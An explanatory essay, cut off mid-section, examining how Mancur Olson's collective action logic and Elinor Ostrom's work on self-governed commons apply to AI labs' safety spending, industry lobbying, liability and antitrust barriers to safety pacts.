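# Limits of Applying Olson's Collective Action Logic to AI Labs and AI Regulation

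## Olson's model and the case for applying it to AI

Collective action problems arise when several people or organisations want the same outcome and each would rather leave the others to provide it. The American economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest usually won't organise to pursue it unless the group is small or something forces or rewards its members to contribute. Political scientists of the time mostly assumed that they would. Writers on artificial intelligence use Olson's reasoning to explain why AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, may spend less on safety than the labs themselves would like. They also use it to explain why the industry has more influence over legislators than the far larger public affected by its products.

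### What Olson argued

Olson took a competitive industry as his model. Every firm in it wants a higher price, and together the firms could raise it by holding back output. But a firm that holds back alone sells less and hardly moves the price, so each firm keeps producing and the price falls. The firms face the same difficulty in funding a lobby for a tariff, because a firm that contributes nothing still benefits if the tariff passes. Economists call enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it free riding. Olson used the state to test whether loyalty or conviction would make people pay. States can draw on patriotism and a common culture, yet no major state in modern history has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions.

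In these cases the group wants a public good, which economists usually define as something that nobody can stop others from enjoying and that one person's use doesn't diminish for the rest. Olson needed only the first condition, and he applied it to particular groups. A good is public for a group if, once one member has it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the other members. A parade, for example, is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route but a private good for people who must buy a seat in the stands. A tariff is a public good for the producers and a burden on their customers. Something can therefore be a public good for labs without being good for everyone, so researchers at Oxford who call AI safety a *global* public good are claiming more than Olson's model needs.

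### Who pays, and how much

In Olson's model, V_g is the good's value to the whole group, C is its cost, and F_i is the fraction of the benefit that goes to member i. Member i gains V_i = F_i × V_g and will pay for the good alone only if V_i > C.

That determines whether anyone pays for the good, but not how much of it a paying member buys. Let T be the amount. The member keeps buying until F_i × dV_g/dT = dC/dT, where its own share of the benefit from one more unit equals the cost of that unit. The group as a whole would do best if buying continued until dV_g/dT = dC/dT, where the benefit to all members from one more unit equals its cost. Since F_i is less than one, the member stops too early. Once the member with the largest share has bought what it wants, members with smaller shares have no reason to add more, so the largest member carries most of the cost. Olson called this the "exploitation"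 of the great by the small.

Suppose, for example, that a safety measure costs 30 and is worth 100 in total to five AI labs, whose shares of the benefit are 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10. The largest lab would pay for the measure alone and come out 10 ahead, while the other four would receive benefits worth 60 without paying. Now suppose that extending the measure would cost another 10 and bring the labs another 20 in benefits, divided in the same proportions. The largest lab would decline to pay for the extension because its share would be only 8, and the group would forgo a net gain of 10.

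If the five shares are equal, at 20 each, no lab will pay 30 alone, and the measure fails unless at least two labs agree to split the cost.

In the example with unequal shares, suppose the largest lab's work on the measure also delays its next model, and business worth 15 moves to its rivals. Its net gain is now 40 − 30 − 15 = −5, so it would lose by providing the measure. The five labs together would still be 70 better off with the measure, because the 15 is only a transfer from one lab to the others. Rivalry alone is therefore enough to block provision, even when a group has all the conditions that should help on Olson's account, with few members and one that has a large stake.

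### Kinds of group, and what moves them

The unequal labs, leaving rivalry aside, are what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. The equal labs are an intermediate group. No member would pay alone, but each is large enough for the others to notice whether it contributes, and they may or may not reach an agreement. Olson offered no general solution for such cases, though he thought game theory might help. A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Olson was firm that nobody in such a group contributes without compulsion or a selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether that member contributes. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later disputed how far this holds. Olson's best-known example is the American Medical Association, which attracted doctors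 with its journals and its help against malpractice suits. He considered its lobbying a by-product of providing these benefits.

Members of a group may vote to compel themselves to contribute. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let American unions make membership a condition of employment only if a majority of all eligible workers voted for it in a secret ballot. The law's sponsors apparently expected workers to refuse. Unions won all but four of the 664 ballots in the first four months, with more than 90 per cent of employees in favour, and 97 per cent of the ballots over four years. Yet in the union branches that researchers had studied, often fewer than one member in twenty came to meetings. Olson called this behaviour "a model of rationality", though some observers found it inconsistent. A worker who will not contribute while others shirk may still vote for a rule that makes everyone contribute,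 himself included, much as voters approve taxes they would never pay voluntarily. The same reasoning may help explain why some labs have called for regulation of their own industry.

Olson also distinguished exclusive groups from inclusive ones, a distinction that matters more for AI than its place in the book suggests. Firms that want a higher price form an exclusive group, because the benefit is fixed in amount and what one firm sells at that price another cannot. Members want as few rivals as possible, but any deal among them needs nearly every firm in the market, because a single firm outside it can expand and take the whole gain. Each firm therefore has a reason to hold out for better terms. Firms that want a tax cut form an inclusive group. A newcomer takes nothing from the others and may share the cost of lobbying, so the group welcomes new members and can still succeed if a few firms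 stay out. Olson insisted that the type of group depends on its objective rather than its members, so firms that form an exclusive group in the market can form an inclusive one when they lobby the legislature.

Labs fit this description well. A pact among them to hold back models for longer testing resembles a price cartel because one lab outside it could take the others' customers. A joint campaign against a bill doesn't carry that risk. If Olson was right, labs should find it easier to lobby together than to agree on restraint.

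### The case for labs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave an early and careful version of the argument about safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They wrote that companies make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. They expected each of these incentives to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and its developers have trouble measuring it. Many of the harms fall on people who didn't buy the product. Regulators would need technical knowledge that is hard to get.

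They added a race to these weak incentives, with the largest reward going to whoever finishes first. A company that cuts its testing improves its expected place, so its rivals cut theirs to catch up. All of them end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems. The drug industry also rewards speed, and the explanation they find most plausible for why its firms haven't done the same is that regulation and liability have raised the minimum safety standard every firm must meet.

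They put the choice between two companies in a table. For one of the two, the payoffs are:

| | The other develops responsibly | The other cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **It develops responsibly** | a | b |
| **It cuts corners** | c | d |

If p is the probability that the other company will develop responsibly, then doing likewise is rational when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

The five factors that Askell and colleagues thought would help cooperation are the five letters. High trust is a larger p. Shared upside is a larger a, the value of mutual restraint. Low exposure means that b is not too bad, so that a company whose restraint goes unanswered loses little. Low advantage is a smaller c, the prize for exploiting someone else's restraint, and shared downside is a smaller d. (A footnote in the paper has b and c the wrong way round; the table and the main text are right.)

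Rearranging the condition to p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b) shows when trust can make cooperation rational. With invented payoffs of a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, cooperation is rational if p is above two thirds, so assurances or inspections that raise p could make the difference. If the prize for getting ahead grows so that c = 12, the left side turns negative and no degree of trust is enough. The payoffs then have to change, for instance through fines, which lower c and d, or through customers paying more for a safe product, which raises a and b.

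This is similar to Olson's model but not quite the same. His free rider avoids contributing, while a company that cuts corners in a race also takes something from those that didn't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, therefore distinguishes the two, treating races as direct pressure on safety and free riding as a failure to cooperate on measures that everyone agrees would help. Trust can even have opposite effects in the two cases. If two labs would each fund a measure if the other didn't, each has less reason to fund it the more confident it is that the other will. Askell and colleagues acknowledged in their notes that more trust reduces the incentive to cooperate in games of this kind.

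They also acknowledged that being first may not be worth much, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and often do better, and they described their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They assumed that companies care only about profit, though they said they did not believe this and warned that talking this way could help make it true. Their one-off game also leaves out retaliation and reputation, which make cooperation easier when the same companies deal with each other repeatedly. However, real companies can't always tell whether a rival is keeping its word, which makes cooperation harder.

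Later work suggests what interest the labs might have in common. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a "classic free-rider problem" in which one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, much as the Three Mile Island accident damaged public trust in nuclear power. On that view, legally requiring labs to carry insurance could raise their profits as well as public welfare, which is close to the reasoning of Olson's union members.

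This argument often appears alongside a different one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that many harms fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to prevent them. That is a market failure, but not by itself a collective action problem among labs. In the five-lab example, the 100 is only the measure's value to the labs. If the measure were worth another 500 to the public, labs that cooperated perfectly would still ignore that benefit. Askell and colleagues said their argument applies if companies would themselves prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society, and they believed many did.

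*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found that papers which treat safety as a collective action problem largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They differ mainly over whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. The effect of competition may be less settled than this agreement suggests. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition among those firms generally led them to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The provider was the one that might invest too little, because it did not collect the full value that its safety work created for others, a reason closer to Olson's logic than to a competitive race.

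### The case for lobbying

Applying the model to politics requires fewer adjustments. Olson observed that about two thirds of the organisations in a congressional index of lobbyists from the late 1940s represented business. He attributed this to group size, since most industries contain few enough firms to form a privileged or intermediate group. Consumers and taxpayers are latent groups, and he counted them among the "forgotten groups" that suffer in silence.

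The arithmetic is easy to reproduce for AI. Suppose a safety law would be worth $10 a year to each of 200 million people, or $2 billion in total, and would cost one lab $500 million. Hardly anyone will give up an afternoon for $10, especially when one more letter to a legislator won't change the result. The lab will readily hire lobbyists.

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) draws explicitly on Olson and argues that the weight of the interest groups on each side predicts a political outcome better than opinion polls do, because politicians can safely ignore a preference that will not swing a vote. Callander adds that delay favours the industry, because policymakers learn what harm a technology does only as people use it, and by then the industry and its political power have grown. How much influence an industry gains from its market size depends on how many votes it can deliver and where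 they are, how much money it has, and how much the public likes it.

Spending on lobbyists partly fits this pattern. *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, about a quarter of the total, up from 1,332 in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups did 82 per cent of the hiring, but most of these corporations were not labs. The largest employer was the United States Chamber of Commerce, and hospitals, retailers and arms makers also hired lobbyists. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the thirty largest employers. The group taking an interest in AI looks like business in general, which is much larger than the group in Olson's argument.

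The labs' own spending is more relevant evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*), and Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These sums are small compared with what a single federal law could cost such companies, and each company can afford its lobbying without partners. Election contributions are larger and come from very few donors. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) estimates that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, much of it through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on campaigns.

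Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). This is a problem for the view that concentrated money simply wins, but less of a problem for Olson's theory, which concerns who organises and who doesn't. Olson thought small groups were strong on issues specific to their own industry, where they are often the only organised force, and much weaker on issues that divide a whole nation. A tax ruling on data centres is an industry-specific issue, but AI regulation may be turning into one that divides the nation.

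## Whether AI safety is a public good

Olson's explanation of why labs underspend on safety assumes that a lab that pays for safety can't stop labs that don't pay from benefiting. This assumption holds for only some of the things people call "AI safety", which range from a smaller chance of global disaster to a chatbot that gets its user's tax return right.

### Two tests and four kinds of good

Economists sort goods into four kinds by whether they are excludable and whether they are rival. A good is excludable if its owner can keep out people who haven't paid, at a cost worth bearing, and rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Economists usually define a public good as one that is neither excludable nor rival.

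| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good, such as an oil reserve | Club good, such as a satellite network |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool resource, such as ocean fish | Public good, such as a stable climate |

The examples come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues.

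Technology can change which category a good belongs to. Anyone with an aerial could watch television broadcasts until encryption let broadcasters shut out non-subscribers. According to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020), Elinor and Vincent Ostrom held that excludability and rivalry are matters of degree, and that both depend on the technology and institutions of the time. A lab has more control over excludability than a broadcaster, since it can often make a safety technique excludable just by not publishing it.

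### Ostrom's complaint and the size of the group

Ostrom (2009), in *Analyzing Collective Action*, complained that Olson's definition, which is based only on whether people can be excluded, mixed goods that people use up with goods that they don't. The difference matters most for Olson's claim that larger groups do worse. Adding boats to a fishing ground leaves fewer fish for each, but more people can live behind a flood barrier without reducing anyone's protection, and they may help to pay for it.

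Under Olson's formula, the largest of the five labs in the earlier example would pay the cost of 30 alone, because it gained 40 out of a total of 100 (leaving aside competition between the labs). Suppose five more labs appear. If the measure isn't rival and is worth 10 to each of them, its total value rises to 150. The largest lab's share falls from 40 per cent to about 27 per cent, but that share is still worth 40, so the lab still pays. If the measure is rival and its total value stays at 100, the same share is worth only about 27, so nobody pays.

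Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that when a good costs the same however many people enjoy it, a larger group is more likely to get it. Their example was the fee for connecting a university computer to an international network. Suppose one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay the whole fee. The chance that a group of n users contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 per cent for 10 users, 63 per cent for 100, and almost 100 per cent for 1,000.

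A larger group may even need fewer contributors. In another of their examples, users are willing to give an average of $5 each toward a $125 program. If everyone gives exactly $5, it takes 25 people. If willingness to pay varies, the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 can cover the cost, as can the 16 most generous in a group of 10,000, because the larger group has more people willing to give large amounts.

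Olson has a partial defence. His distinction between exclusive and inclusive groups is in effect one between rival and non-rival benefits, and he noted in a footnote that most of the goods he studied could be shared to a large degree. But as Oliver and Marwell pointed out, he never worked out how sharing affected his argument about group size. They also allowed an exception, which they called extreme but common. When the good costs so much that no member will pay for it, group size makes no difference.

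This weakens the account of lobbying given earlier. A campaign for an AI safety law costs about the same whether the law protects two million people or 200 million. It needs only a few people with unusual amounts of money or conviction, and a population of 200 million contains more of them than a smaller one does. They still have to be able to afford the campaign, and the labs can make it more expensive by spending more to oppose it.

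### Sorting the things called AI safety

The two tests give different answers for different parts of AI safety.

| | Can its holder exclude others? | Does use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low risk of catastrophe | No | No | Public |
| Published safety research | No | No | Public |
| Unpublished safety research | Yes, until it leaks | No | Club |
| Evaluation tools shared among members | Yes | No | Club |
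| A product that is reliable for its buyer | Yes | Partly | Private, or club if many buyers share one model |
| Expert staff and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |

Of the goods that AI safety work produces, only the low risk of catastrophe and the published research are public goods. A lab can charge for a reliable product, and a group of labs can charge dues for access to its evaluation tools. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a review written with Seth Baum, de Neufville (2021) noted that individual and group interests are usually easiest to align when a good is excludable and not rival. If most safety spending went on goods like these, free riding would explain little about that spending.

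That argument depends on customers paying for reliability, but Askell and colleagues doubted that buyers could judge it. Tsoy's more hopeful result comes from a theoretical model and doesn't establish that real customers pay more for safer products. Even well-informed customers would have a reason to pay only for their own protection. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' records, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen.

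An Olsonian can also reply that the excludable goods are mostly inputs to a public one. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the core good, safe and controllable AI, from the tools that help provide it, which may be excludable or rival. A lab that hires safety researchers buys a private good, because nobody else can employ the same people at the same time. But if their work makes a catastrophe less likely, everyone benefits, and the lab has reason to count only its own share of that benefit when deciding how many to hire.

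Exclusion is also wasteful when the good isn't rival. A lab that withholds a safety technique saves nothing by keeping it from another lab, and an accident at the other lab could harm both. The technique also may not stay secret for long. Blomquist and colleagues expect methods for interpreting or strengthening models to spread through the field eventually, even if intellectual property rules delay them.

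METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a recent case of exclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it access to internal data but kept the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material.

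In its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone can read and use these judgements, so they are public goods. Most of the best evidence about the acceleration remains a club good that outsiders can't check. This is a loss because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other readers might have chosen different ones.

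Anthropic's motive for the redactions is harder to classify, because they are consistent with protecting its lead, protecting the public, or both. The redacted information isn't rival, since Anthropic would still have it after a competitor read it. Anthropic's lead is rival, however, and sharing the information could shrink it. So a lab may guard a non-rival good for the same reason that a firm guards its customers. But if faster rivals would also make the race more dangerous, withholding the information may itself have contributed to public safety.

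### The Oxford paper's case and its doubts

Blomquist and colleagues apply the free-rider argument to countries as well as companies. They argue that treating AI safety as a global public good gives governments a reason to fund safety work and to coordinate with each other, as they have tried to do on climate and disease. They also use Olson's idea of a privileged group to suggest that a powerful state might set and enforce safety standards for its own sake, and that other countries would benefit without contributing. They add that a state acting alone could intensify the AI race.

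Their most technical doubt about describing AI safety as a public good concerns what they call the "safety-capability paradox". Safety work often needs capable models and often makes models more capable. Better tools for understanding a model's internal workings help its developers supervise it, but can also help someone build a more powerful and riskier application. Incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capability than research on reliability or on making models pursue the intended goals. A state may refuse to share such research for fear of strengthening a competitor, and companies may label capability work as safety work.

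A lab gets a private reward from safety research that also improves its product. Safety is then a by-product, as lobbying was for the American Medical Association. One would expect labs to fund this research fairly freely but be reluctant to share it. Work that offers no commercial advantage, such as planning for incidents that may never happen, is easier to share but more likely to go unfunded, so free riding should be worst for this kind of work.

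The other main doubt is about responsibility. A few labs and states create most of the danger, and people can reasonably ask them to act. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could dilute this responsibility by spreading it over everyone who benefits. It could also discourage companies from investing in safety if people expected them to pay for it and then give away the results. They suggest starting with local and national rules. Nuclear safety developed this way, as the Three Mile Island accident led to improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards.

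This is a serious objection to the slogan but a weaker one to Olson's model, which predicts who will contribute and doesn't determine who should.

### How separate efforts combine

The classification so far leaves out how labs' efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described other possibilities, in which the smallest or largest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets.

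Suppose three labs make safety efforts of 9, 6 and 2. They get 17 if safety is an additive good, 2 if it is a weakest-link good, and 9 if it is a best-shot good.

The additive good is the case Olson had in mind, and its central problem is free riding. The lab that contributes 2 gets the same 17 as the others, and would still get 15 if it contributed nothing. Blomquist and colleagues give the joint development of safety assessment standards as an example from AI.

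With a weakest-link good, the lab contributing 2 gains nothing from the others' extra effort. If it cut its own effort to zero, everyone's safety would fall to zero, including its own. The lab contributing 9 wastes 7 units and has reason to drop to 2. The lab contributing 2 might go up to 6 if it were sure the others would stay at 6 or above. The difficulty is getting the labs to match each other at a high level, and inspections or credible promises can help. A lab that can't afford to match the rest or doesn't care to remains a problem. The others might pay to bring it up to their level, but each would rather someone else paid.

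A best-shot good needs only one provider that is able and willing to do the work. If one lab finds a way to prove mathematically that a model will behave safely, and publishes it, the other labs' lesser efforts add nothing. Labs are still tempted to free ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Free riding does no harm if one lab still provides the good, but there is a risk that every lab will wait for another to do so.

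A low risk of catastrophe is only approximately a weakest-link good. One careless lab could cause a catastrophe, but the other labs' precautions also reduce the total risk. Suppose three labs have independent chances of 1, 2 and 10 per cent of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90), or about 12.7 per cent. If the most dangerous lab halves its risk, the total falls to about 7.8 per cent. If the safest lab eliminates its risk, the total falls only to about 11.8 per cent. The most dangerous lab matters most, but the other labs' temptation to skimp on precautions matters too.

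Oliver and Marwell's formula for the chance that a group contains at least one generous member can also be used to calculate the chance that it contains at least one careless member. If one lab in a hundred is reckless enough to cause a disaster, the chance that at least one such lab exists is about 10 per cent with 10 labs and 63 per cent with 100. Adding labs therefore raises both the chance of a safety breakthrough and the chance of an accident.

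### Unsafe AI as pollution

Some of the strongest objections to calling AI safety a public good come from people who prefer to compare unsafe AI to pollution. On this view, a lab that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on outsiders who never agreed to it, much as a factory does when it pollutes a river. People would normally say that the factory is doing damage and should pay for it, not that it is failing to contribute to the public good of clean water.

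Describing safety as a public good is compatible with describing unsafe AI as pollution, since reducing a harm that falls on everyone is a public good, but the two descriptions imply different obligations. If safety is a contribution, a lab that tests its models thoroughly is doing the world a favour and might reasonably ask for a subsidy, whereas if unsafe AI is pollution, the lab is obliged to do the testing or pay damages. The comparison with pollution keeps responsibility on the labs, which answers the worry about diluting it. It also explains why labs underspend on safety without assuming a collective action problem among them.

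A court can make a lab pay damages for the harm it causes, or a regulator can tax the risk or forbid it. These remedies are simpler than an agreement among labs, because a lab that expects to bear the full cost of the harm will take the right precautions out of self-interest.

Liability for damages works only as long as the lab can pay. Suppose a test costs $50 million and reduces the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point. If the accident would do $100 billion of harm, the test prevents $100 million of expected harm and is worth its cost. But if the lab has only $20 billion, the test saves it just $20 million in expected damages, so it will skip the test. If the accident would do $10 trillion of harm, the test is worth $10 billion to society and still only $20 million to the lab. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Liability thus gives the weakest incentive,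 relative to the harm, in the cases that worry people most, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court in which to sue. Compulsory insurance would increase the damages that could be paid, but insurers can run out of money too.

Regulation can avoid this limit because it can apply before any harm occurs. A regulator can require the $50 million test and fine a lab that skips it, whether or not an accident follows. The fine only has to exceed the cost of the test, and a large lab can pay a fine of that size. For catastrophic risks, the pollution view therefore depends more on regulation than on damages.

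Somebody still has to get the regulation passed. Oliver and Marwell pointed out that the cost of cleaning up pollution rises roughly with the number of polluters, but the cost of winning a law that makes them clean up does not. Such a law protects people whether or not they campaigned for it. Treating unsafe AI as pollution may spare the labs a collective action problem over testing, but the public then has one over passing the law.

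## What self-governed commons show about labs and states

Olson expected people who share an interest to leave the work to others unless something compels or rewards them. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Ostrom (2000) called this the "zero contribution thesis" and argued that it contradicts everyday life, in which many people vote, pay taxes and volunteer. She agreed that the temptation to free ride is universal, but thought groups often overcome it without an outside authority. If she was right, labs might be able to restrain themselves.

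### What people do in experiments

In a typical public-good experiment, each of ten players receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. For every 10 units a player puts in, each of the ten gets back 5. The contribution is worth 50 to the group but leaves the contributor 5 worse off, so a selfish player gives nothing. If the game is repeated and everyone knows which round is the last, selfish players should still give nothing in any round, because they can foresee that nobody will give in the last round, or in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

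Real players give between 40 and 60 per cent of their money in the first round. Contributions then fall, and over 70 per cent of players give nothing in a round they have been told is the last. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the early generosity. When researchers told experienced players that a game would last 10, 40 or 60 rounds, contributions fell more slowly in the longer games.

When players talk face to face, they contribute more, and their contributions stay higher to the end of the game, even though nobody enforces their promises. Promises sent by computer are much less effective. Players will also spend their own money to punish those who give too little, which a selfish player would never do, since the whole group shares the benefit.

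Ostrom explained these results by supposing that some people are selfish, some are willing to pay to punish free riders, and many are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do. Conditional cooperators can become less willing to cooperate when others let them down. In one experiment, 40 per cent of 136 players said they preferred mutual cooperation to taking advantage of a cooperative partner, although taking advantage paid more. Only 19 per cent stated this preference among 72 players who had played 12 rounds with changing partners, many of whom had let them down.

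The collapse in the last round is a bad sign for AI. If labs believe they are near the end of the race that Askell and colleagues described, they have less reason to protect a reputation for cooperating, and their models may be at their most dangerous by then. A clause in OpenAI's charter might help. It commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it. But *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or say how close the project must be.

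### What lasting commons have in common

Ostrom's evidence from outside the laboratory came mainly from common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She cited the economist Pranab Bardhan's study of 48 irrigation systems in India, which found that canals were in worse repair where farmers thought a local elite had made the rules. Of the 480 farmers Bardhan interviewed, those who said most farmers had made the rules had a better opinion of the rules and thought other farmers obeyed them more. Wherever a government agency allocated the water, villagers reported frequent rule-breaking, and farmers tended to pay less into the village fund. Some of the causation may run the other way, since villages that already cooperate well are better able to write their own rules.

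Ostrom found that self-governed commons which had lasted for generations tended to share eight features, which she called design principles:

1. Clear boundaries determine who may use the resource.
2. Rules limit its use, suit local conditions and relate what users receive to what they put in.
3. Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
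5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government at least recognises the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems contain smaller ones, each with rules of its own.

The first penalty is often too small to make cheating unprofitable. It works because the offender learns that others have noticed, and everyone else is reassured that cheats get caught. Conditional cooperators can then keep cooperating without fear of being exploited.

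### How labs measure up

Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so the labs are easy to identify, but keeping others out is harder. A fishing village may be able to bar strangers from its waters, but American labs can't stop a newcomer or a Chinese company from building a model. Ostrom noted that some commons collapsed quickly in areas of rapid settlement, where newcomers hadn't learned to trust the existing users or follow their norms.

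It is also unclear whether labs are the right members. They would write the rules of any pact among themselves, but the rest of the public would bear much of the risk, so a pact could succeed for the labs and still leave the public worse off. From the public's point of view, the labs look more like Bardhan's local elites than his self-governing farmers. Ostrom remarked in 2009 that gangs and cartels are forms of collective action too.

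Monitoring is harder for labs than for farmers, who can often see whether a neighbour is taking water out of turn. Ostrom described a model in which selfish players drive out trustworthy ones if nobody can tell them apart. The trustworthy ones survive in substantial numbers if players can tell the difference even somewhat better than chance.

Outside assessors could provide such a signal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving independent evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Within a day Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Anthropic moved first without a guarantee that its rivals would follow, and OpenAI followed, as conditional cooperators would. But admitting assessors is a small sacrifice compared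 with delaying a model, so we can't infer that either lab would match a larger one. Ostrom's monitors also answered to the whole group, whereas an assessor depends for access on the lab it is watching. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that the lab may also control some of what other labs learn.

Monitors need something definite to measure. On 23 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence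 to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew.

An agreed limit on perplexity would do for labs roughly what a fixed share of the water does for farmers. Perplexity is an imperfect measure, because a lab could stay within the limit and still pull ahead through further training that makes its model much better at practical tasks but no better at predicting ordinary text.

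A pact would also need penalties. A village can, as a last resort, expel an offender, who then loses the use of the resource. A lab expelled from a pact keeps its models and customers, and no longer has to observe the limits. The remaining labs could deny it something they share, such as evaluation tools, but that would deter cheating only if the lab valued the tools more than the lead it would gain.

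### What antitrust law allows

American labs are most unusual with respect to Ostrom's seventh principle, the right to organise. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these outright, including price fixing, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. Felstead argued that a court could easily treat a joint pause in development as a restriction on output, one of the main things the act was meant to prevent. Self-governed fisheries often exist mainly to restrict output, by setting quotas on the catch.

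Sharing test results or accident reports is probably safer legally than a joint pause, but legal uncertainty alone can deter companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, and Felstead suggested that they may have limited the tests this way for fear of regulators. The two federal antitrust agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. An existing law gives some protection to joint research, but not to agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposed that Congress extend it to temporary restrictions that are demonstrably linked to safety.

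Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss safety. Europe can't offer an equivalent because Brussels abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin noted. But in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before addressing safety. He is right about precautions that a lab can take alone. But face-to-face talk was among the most reliable ways to raise cooperation in the experiments, and it is what nervous lawyers are most likely to discourage.

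Legal uncertainty also gives each member a kind of veto. Ostrom observed that users without official recognition have to rely almost entirely on unanimity to change their rules, because anyone who loses a vote can complain to the authorities and threaten the arrangement. A lab that disliked a new safety limit could likewise complain to an antitrust agency.

### Why firms may not behave like villagers

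The best case against applying Ostrom's findings to labs may come from her own later work. In her 2009 paper, she accepted the economist Armen Alchian's argument that competitive markets eliminate businesses that don't maximise profits. The selfish model of behaviour therefore works well in such markets, even though it fails in many villages. Her earlier paper reported that people in market experiments come close to the selfish prediction within about five rounds.

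This reply holds even if all lab executives are conditional cooperators. A farmer who limits his water use can still farm the next year, but a company that gives up profit may lose its customers and investors to one that doesn't. Competition would then remove cooperative companies, whatever their executives wanted.

How far this applies depends on how quickly competition hurts labs that show restraint. There are only a few leading labs, and investors have funded them through years of losses, so a lab can probably survive some costly choices. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. This suggests that it has some leeway, though a company may have several reasons to postpone a share sale. Alchian's argument is a problem mainly for precautions that customers won't pay for, since safety measures that pay for themselves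 don't put a lab at a disadvantage.

The speed of change in AI is a separate difficulty. Ostrom listed rapid technological change among the threats to self-governed commons. The rules of these commons often took generations to develop, and they worked because they suited local conditions. A rule about AI models may be out of date before anyone has learned whether it works.

### Two industries that tried

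Evidence about firms is more useful here than evidence about villages, and two American industries provide some. Nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island. Chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Both industries had learned that one company's accident could ruin the reputation of the rest.

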